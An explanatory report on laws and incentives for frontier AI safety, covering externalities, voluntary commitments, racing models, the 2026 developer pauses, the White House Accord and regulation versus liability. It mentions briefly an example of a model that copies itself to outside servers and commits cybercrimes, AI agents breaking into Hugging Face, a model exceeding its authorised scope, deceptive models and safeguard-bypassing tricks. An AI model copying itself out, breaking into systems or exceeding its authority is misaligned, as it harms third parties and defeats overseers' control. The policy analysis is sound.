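# Laws to Change AI Developers' Incentives: Rules on Model Behaviour, Duties on Developers and Support for Safety Research

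## Why developers may underinvest in safety

A few companies build the most capable AI models. They start from foundation models, which developers train on very broad data to serve many purposes, from writing code to answering medical questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for those that could threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

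Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, in the United States. They put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A law aimed at these companies needs a measurable threshold, and the usual candidates are revenue, spending and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at $100 million of computing cost as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor proxy. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have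 the law cover companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development.

Tests, safeguards and safety research cost AI developers money and delay releases by weeks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the economist's benchmark, under which a company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent, including harm to others. A company left to itself mostly counts the harm it would suffer. In an invented example, a month of extra testing costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, $20 million of which would have fallen on the developer. The testing would bring society a net benefit of $150 million but leave the developer $30 million worse off.

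The claim that AI companies underinvest in safety is an inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

### Four gaps in the incentives

A factory that dumps waste into a river saves money, while the fishermen downstream bear the damage. Economists call this an externality: a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt strangers matters a great deal for AI. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can take their business elsewhere, so the developer bears some of the loss. Trout's contrasting example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims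 were never customers, so they have no business to take elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Much of the legislation in this field targets catastrophic risk, which several US laws and bills define, in varying words, as roughly a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

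A company's spending on safety can also benefit other firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The provider may spend too little on safety because these firms do not fully pay it for the value that its safety work creates.

Competition is another reason developers may underinvest in safety, since a developer that takes time for safety checks may release its model after a rival that doesn't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own Charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Trout observes that a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors and have to close or sell, so its managers feel that danger far more keenly than the danger of a rare accident.

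Economists' models suggest that such races need not become a "race to the bottom". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several of them. Armstrong and colleagues find that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of one disaster. The firms can go on racing for ever if the risk is low, but they do not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when each firm can hide what its systems can do. If that last result holds for real companies, legislators have a reason to care about disclosure besides informing consumers.

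*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always make products more dangerous. Tsoy finds that rivalry among the firms building on a model generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Drug makers also compete hard but seldom cut safety to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators, who must approve a drug before it reaches the market, courts, which award damages, and insurers and doctors, who favour medicines with a proven record. On this account, the problem is that AI developers compete without these checks. Most AI applications face little or no approval process, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

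Developers in a race are also more likely to neglect safety problems that customers don't notice. Trout argues that developers surely work hard to stop models from presenting invented claims as fact, because such errors annoy customers and slow adoption. Protection against a rare disaster, by contrast, wins few sales. As signs of neglect, he cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, OpenAI's decision to disband the team it had set up to study how to control superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence all dates from 2025 or earlier and is suggestive at best. The survey, for example, does not measure how much safety work companies do.

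Safety research can produce something close to what economists call a public good: people can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. For example, once a developer publishes a new method for detecting when a model deceives its users, or the staff who devised it change employers, rival developers can use it without having paid for the research. Trout adds that exploratory research has high upfront costs, and that each developer has fewer sales over which to spread them when more rivals share the market.

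The argument does not cover every kind of safety work. Companies have put great effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it makes the product better to use. Discoveries that make models more powerful also leak. Anderljung and colleagues found that others commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. But a company can earn revenue from a year's lead in capability and very little from a year's lead in preventing a disaster that may never come, so leaks probably do more damage to research on preventing disasters.

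The last gap is that a court can't collect more than a defendant has. An uninsured driver with $500 can pay only $500 in damages, however much harm she causes. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Because she can't pay the full damages a court could award, they don't fully deter her. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) takes this reasoning from the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed that a party disregards any liability above its assets. Trout points to studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

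Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, assessed whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by considering whether each could pay a bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Several start-ups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. His financial data are from mid-2025 and are badly out of date for companies growing this fast. The more durable point is that a catastrophe could cause more than $20 billion in damage, a figure he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Damages of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of every company on his list. Even so, Trout changed his mind and came to think that developers' inability to pay matters less than the race for market share. He guesses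 that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, which is a reasonable intuition but only an intuition.

These gaps in incentives need different remedies. Making a developer liable for harm to third parties motivates it only up to the value of its assets, and doesn't reward it for research that its rivals can copy. Grants can fund that research, but they don't slow the race between developers.

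### What already pushes developers towards safety

Customers give developers some reason to invest in safety. Banks and hospitals will not build on a model they cannot rely on, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that a company can lose its users' trust by making a risky release. Companies also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor operators found that the public blamed all of them for the failings of one, and they set up a body to inspect each other's plants. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, but he stresses that it was backed by a federal regulator with the power to revoke licences. The operators also acted only after the accident. A shared reputation is another public good, because each company is tempted to let the others protect it.

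Staff have leverage because they are scarce and, in California, free to join a competitor. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman resigned. The episode is good evidence that employees can influence a developer, but no evidence that they will make it more cautious.

Consumer-protection law already forbids companies to deceive buyers, and a false claim about safety can count as deception. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, imposes a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that courts may hold AI developers to the standard of experts, and that common practice in testing and outside audits is becoming the baseline for what counts as reasonable. Courts have also begun to let claims over software design proceed.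 *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes one such case, *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss negligence and product-liability claims about the design of an algorithm. The ruling did not establish that the company was at fault.

Claims against developers are still hard to win. The developer can argue that a user who bypassed the model's safeguards broke the chain of causation. Some AI providers also limit their liability in their terms of use, though these terms do not ordinarily bind people who never agreed to them.

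These pressures work better against frequent, visible harms to paying customers than against rare, enormous harms to everyone else. Developers have tried to address some of the rarer harms with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute makes binding. Many have published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anderljung and colleagues, who included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

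### What a law can act on

Legal instruments for AI safety are easier to compare once sorted by the thing they act on.

- The model's behaviour. A behavioural rule lays down what a model may, must or must not output or do. Utah requires chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic.
- The developer's conduct. A developer duty binds the company: to publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo an audit, or produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bommasani and colleagues describe a New York bill, which has since become law as the RAISE Act, as a way to get frontier companies to adopt and publish protocols against the most severe risks.
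- The cost of causing harm. Liability, compulsory insurance and fines scaled to damage belong here. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in damage.
- The cost or reward of research. A research incentive makes safety research cheaper, better rewarded, compulsory or legally safer to do. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect society's systems against AI risks. A safe harbour, which protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions, can do the same job for outside researchers without spending public money.

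One statute can combine these kinds of law. SB 1047, for example, included both safety plans and damages. In the United States, a federal statute can also preempt, or displace, state laws of any of these kinds.

People call both behavioural rules and developer duties "AI safety law", which often confuses arguments about whether such law works. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The answer breaches a rule on outputs, however long the developer spent on testing. A regulator enforcing a rule on procedure checks instead whether the developer ran the tests that its plan called for. A developer that ran them all may have broken no rule even though its model did harm, while one that skipped them has broken the rule even if its model never gives a bad answer.

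Scholars of regulation have older names for this contrast. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, from management-based regulation, which requires the firm to assess its own risks and plan for them. Judging results is appealingly simple. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the only question is whether the outcome was achieved, and that the test is the same for a machine as for a person. But it also notes that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance.

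Some dangers produce no output the public sees. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of how a company handles its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. They also argue that much of the value of regulating frontier AI now lies in finding out which properties of a model are dangerous, which the drafter of a rule on outputs would already need to know. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, go further and call fixed barriers unrealistic for AI, preferring duties on how a company manages risk. Their argument is persuasive for harms that nobody can describe in advance, but weaker for a requirement like Utah's, which is short and which an inspector can check by questioning the chatbot. Management duties also have a weakness, because the company that writes the plan knows far more about its models than the official who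 reads it.

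## Are voluntary commitments enough?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, guard them against theft and report publicly on their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The federal government used voluntary commitments again in September 2026, when President Trump and six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

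### What promises are good for

Companies can make and change voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can pass and amend laws. The governors of California and New York signed laws on frontier developers only in September and December 2025, more than two years after the first White House commitments. If a company finds that one of its safety tests measures the wrong thing, it can replace the test at once, whereas a test written into a statute stays there until the legislature amends it. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one policy across countries with different laws.

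Voluntary commitments also let legislators see a practice in use before they require it. The best example is the safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first published frameworks to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 California and New York had both passed laws requiring large developers to do so. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the first year of those commitments, reports that several interviewees valued them as working prototypes for legislation.

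CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills with the EU's code of practice and two sets of industry standards, found that the bills that passed were the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did. That is fine if the industry's habits are sound, but it suggests that companies' voluntary practices can limit what the law requires of them. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills both required outside evaluation of models, but both bills lost the requirement before they became law.

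The remaining argument for voluntary commitments is that they are easier on newcomers. A commitment burdens only the companies that make it, while heavy regulation can leave a market to a few large firms. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) take this concern seriously in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. But a statute can avoid most of this problem by exempting companies below a threshold of revenue or computing power, so concern for newcomers is a weak reason to prefer voluntary commitments.

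However, nobody has to keep a voluntary commitment. Wang and colleagues note that a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify. Signing can also create the illusion of action. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design in its sample, because the same companies define what safety means, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

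### Why breaking a promise pays

A promise can fail even if it is made in good faith. Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise to spend three extra months testing every new model. If both keep the promise, each earns $40 million from its next model. If only A skips the tests, it reaches the market first and earns $57 million, while B earns $25 million. If both skip them, neither gains a lead, customers are warier, and each earns $35 million. These figures are invented, but the outcomes of a race typically rank in this order.

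| Profit in $ million (A, B) | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the promise | 40, 40 | 25, 57 |
| A breaks the promise | 57, 25 | 35, 35 |

A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, earning $57 million instead of $40 million if B keeps its promise, and $35 million instead of $25 million if B breaks it. The same goes for B. So both break their promises and earn $35 million each, although they would have earned $40 million each if both had kept them. None of these sums includes harm to the public, which may be much larger than the companies' losses.

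A penalty can change the outcome if the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is large enough. The most that A can gain from a breach is $17 million, so an expected penalty above that makes keeping the promise the better choice whatever B does. If the authorities catch only one breach in four, the penalty itself has to exceed $68 million. With an expected penalty of only $12 million, a company still gains by breaking the promise if its rival keeps it, but not if the rival breaks it too. The result is that one company keeps the promise and the other profits by breaking it.

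### Repeated play, reputation and verification

Developers release models repeatedly, so breaking a promise now can cost them money later. Suppose B keeps its promises until it sees A break one, and then never keeps another. By breaking a promise, A gains $17 million once but loses $5 million in every later round, because it earns $35 million instead of $40 million. The breach doesn't pay if A values each round at 77% or more of the one before. If B needs two rounds to discover the breach, A collects the $17 million twice, and the threshold rises to 88%. Verification helps deter breaches by shortening this delay.

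A company that expects the next model to decide the race cares very little about what happens afterwards. The threat of retaliation therefore no longer deters it from breaking its commitments, just when the stakes are highest.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with such a prize at the end. In each round, two companies each secretly choose between safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Unsafe development also earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The race ends at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds, and the leader wins a large prize. However, the winner may lose everything, and this becomes more likely the more often it chose unsafe development.

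The theoretical benchmark for this game, from earlier work by Domingos and Han, depends heavily on that danger. If a winner that was always unsafe has a 10% chance of losing everything, the most common strategy is to be unsafe throughout. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy. When Domingos and Han had people play the game, players' choices were most clearly associated with the rival's last move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first move. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are only tentative evidence that early conduct in a race shapes what follows.

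Reputation works through customers instead of rivals. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the public sometimes finds out that a developer has ignored safety, and then nobody adopts its product for that round. If exposure cost company A its whole $57 million, a 30% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it. The real loss would be smaller, and the required chance higher, because few customers would abandon a good model entirely over a skipped test for a danger they will probably never meet.

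In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when two firms share the risk of one disaster, a low risk leads them to race and a high risk favours a slower pace. In a middle range of risk, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does whichever it expects the other to do.

A promise could be very useful in this middle range even without a penalty, because it gives each firm a reason to expect the other to show restraint. Firms are also more likely to keep to the slower pace if safety research moves faster or if they are more patient. They are less likely to do so if they can conceal their progress, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

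*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is more pessimistic about voluntary commitments. In its model, three developers compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If one developer adopts the pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. With the paper's numbers, racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, so these figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

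The two models differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh let each firm react to what the other does, while the developers in the more pessimistic model choose one research share for the whole race. Real developers can react, but they see their rivals' public releases much better than their rivals' internal work, so their situation is probably somewhere between the two models.

Han and colleagues come closest to modelling a voluntary agreement. In their model, developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and those that refuse can take risks without punishment. A developer that signs and then breaks the pledge is slowed down as punishment, either by the other signatory, at some loss to itself, or by an outside institution. The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and a signatory paired with a developer that refused also takes risks.

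Without pledges or penalties, developers in the model drift into unsafe development at some levels of risk, even though they would do best if all were safe. If unsafe development is 50% faster than safe development, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Pledges backed by punishment restore much of the safe behaviour, but some developers sign the pledge and ignore it when punishment hurts the punisher a lot relative to its target. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's own winnings, so the case for not punishing developers that refuse to sign doesn't carry over to dangers that fall on the public.

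American developers would also find it legally risky to punish or restrain each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* considers a scheme in which every developer agrees with a shared auditor to pause some of its work whenever any developer's model fails a dangerous-capability test. Antitrust law might treat this as an agreement among rivals to restrict output. A company that pauses on its own runs less risk because it has made no agreement, and a pause required by law would not violate antitrust law. Even a company eager to keep its promises could therefore accept this argument for legislation.

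Promises between countries face similar difficulties. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that an agreement to pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement becomes harder to maintain over time, because a country with more computing power can catch up in secret more quickly.

### What companies did with their promises

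Wang and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

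Scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but many earned those points without effort because they make no models that generate either.

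The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and it may have good reasons not to. A company can earn a point for a policy that it undermines elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show what companies would have done without the promises. It does show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public had no way to check compliance with about half of their promises.

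Vague wording made compliance easy. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. The newsletter Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward programmes that met the wording but excluded important problems, such as tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety work, told Transformer that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

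The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made more specific promises. Each would publish a framework naming the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that the details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said formal regulation would have to back it up.

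METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with published frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the deadline, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had published only a draft, and others, including the Chinese developer 01.AI, had published nothing. METR later counted twelve companies with frameworks, and by then twenty had signed. The promise did prompt some companies to publish, since several did so close to the deadline. But it is much easier to see that a framework exists than to know whether a company will follow it when a profitable model crosses one of its thresholds.

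Companies also write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. The group campaigns for binding rules, so its summary deserves some caution, but one of the changes is publicly documented. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

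In the two-developer game, this is the move from "we keep the promise" to "we keep it unless that would lose us the race". That is a reasonable position for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, and arguably more honest than a pledge it would not have kept. It is still a problem for legislators, because the old pledge was meant for a moment of danger, and a developer is most likely to release a model too early when competition is close. The episode also shows that a company free to correct a bad rule overnight can drop a burdensome one just as quickly.

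### The pauses of 2026

Developers did stop some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also gave up a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

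These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product, though no statute required it to. Yet each company acted after trouble with its own systems, chose what to stop, and decided when it was safe to resume. The pauses are also weak evidence of how companies would handle a model that makes it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon. Such a model does not immediately expose its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, as an agent that breaks into other people's computers does.

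ARI recounts that in June the administration had effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and had asked OpenAI to withhold a release for a time. When an administration is willing to do this, companies that pause are no longer acting on goodwill alone.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they supported this, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for doing so. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

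Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The models above would predict this pattern, because hosting an evaluator reduces a company's lead only a little, while the steps that would slow the race need everyone to join.

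### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026) and commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

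This is a better design than the 2023 commitments because it brings in someone from outside the company. But it has no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and may have some say over the tests. It also has no penalties, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring.

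Parts of the accord are now easier to check because they have deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well. Journalists will be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but none of these milestones includes publishing the auditor's findings.

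The federal government's other voluntary scheme is even harder to judge from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit their most advanced models for up to a month of national-security vetting before release. ARI (2026) published a coalition letter in September in which advocates asked the president to release the still-confidential framework for this review. A developer's customers and rivals can't hold it to confidential terms, though officials may be able to.

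The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the agreement and concludes that the agreement won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still make a fast race safer by prompting more safety work. In the model, though, requiring every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on speed would cut it to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption at the top of the paper's range, and the difference between the two results depends on how much extra time helps safety research, which nobody has measured.

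### An older scheme with measured results

It's too early to measure whether AI companies' promises prevent harm, but the chemical industry has a long record of self-regulation. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours that every member had to adopt. For years the scheme had no outside inspections or real penalties.

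*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary scheme, with that of other chemical companies. It found no sign that the scheme had sped up members' progress, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. One likely reason is that heavily polluting companies could join and benefit from the other members' reputation.

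For accidents, by contrast, the same two economists estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most pollution spreads beyond the site. Companies may therefore have used the scheme's advice when it saved them money and neglected it when the benefit went to strangers. If AI companies are similar, voluntary commitments should work fairly well against failures that embarrass or cripple the developer, but badly against those that mostly hurt others.

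### When a promise can stand in for a law

A legislator deciding whether to leave a matter to a promise can put four conditions to it.

- Outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit the kind of company that signs it, and come with a public report on what the company did. "Advance AI safety research" fails this, while "hire an outside auditor by 31 December" passes.
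- The companies that could gain from breaking it have all signed. One powerful developer outside the agreement can be enough to make the others regret their restraint.
- A breach costs more than it earns, counting the chance that nobody notices. The cost may come from customers, rivals, a contract or a regulator in the background, such as the one that stood behind the nuclear industry's inspectors. It has to arrive before the damage is beyond repair.
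- The company can't drop the promise when it starts to hurt. A fixed term or a long public notice period would do, and so would a statute that makes a company's own framework binding.

A promise to publish a safety framework meets these conditions fairly well, since anyone can see whether the document exists and writing it takes little effort. Promises to protect model weights fail the first condition for most companies, although a trusted auditor could check them without exposing any secrets. A pledge to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous fails all four conditions at present. Outsiders can't see the work, not every rival has made the same pledge, a company could gain enormously by carrying on, and Anthropic has already shown how easily a company can withdraw.

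A short law may be enough to fix a promise that fails only one condition. For example, a duty to publish audit findings would let outsiders check the Accord, and an antitrust exemption would let developers agree on a joint pause. The pledge to stop fails on cost, so the legislature has to supply the $17 million itself.

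## Choosing between a rule, a fine and a subsidy

A legislature that wants companies to take more care can order them to, charge them for the harm they cause, or pay part of the cost of preventing it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulation, which sets precautions before anything goes wrong, with liability, which makes whoever caused an accident pay for it afterwards. A fine for causing harm gives a company much the same incentive as liability, but the state collects the money and doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Shavell named four factors that decide whether regulation or liability works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

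### Shavell's four factors applied to frontier AI

Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more about their own risks than the regulator does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is and so has to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company chooses its precautions using what it knows about its own risk.

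Frontier developers surely know more about their models than officials do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They recommend that the law begin mostly with broad principles, that regulators watch closely how developers follow them, and that specific rules come later. However, a single standard is less of a problem for frontier AI than for most industries, because a regulator with only five to ten developers to watch can get to know each of them.

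Regulators may also know things that companies don't. In an extension of the 1983 model, only the regulator can see a danger common to all companies. Companies that underestimate this danger take too little care even if they would have to pay for all the harm, and a legal standard can correct their mistake. An intelligence agency, for example, may know more than a developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in frontier AI, a young industry with many start-ups. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a founder who is sure that a model is harmless.

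Liability is weaker when a company couldn't pay or expects nobody to sue. In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident, h is the harm, and y is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. In a hypothetical case, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the company has $20 billion, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. The company's expected loss from an accident is then $10 billion, so it takes only the precautions that would be justified if the harm were $10 billion.

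On Trout's mid-2025 figures, some frontier start-ups probably couldn't pay even $20 billion, so for catastrophes this factor strongly favours regulation. The prospect of a government bailout, which Trout lists among the things that distort companies' incentives, would weaken liability further. Charging companies for risk before any accident would avoid part of the problem. If a $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the company can afford a charge of that size. But the regulator has to estimate that probability without a record of past catastrophes.

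Some AI harms are much more likely to lead to lawsuits than others. According to Shavell, injurers can escape lawsuits because victims can't trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread thinly over many people. Both could easily apply to AI. A fraudster may use several companies' models in one scheme, making the harm hard to trace. If a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million people $50 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no one has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A family whose relative followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is in a better position to sue, because it may have a record of the conversation.

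For ordinary accidents, liability is cheaper to run than regulation, since courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This difference matters little for frontier AI. If a regulator spent $10 million a year inspecting each of ten developers, the total would be $100 million a year, and preventing one $1 billion disaster every ten years would cover it. Finding inspectors who understand the models is a larger problem. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build up this capacity quickly, and note that broad principles cost more to enforce than specific rules.

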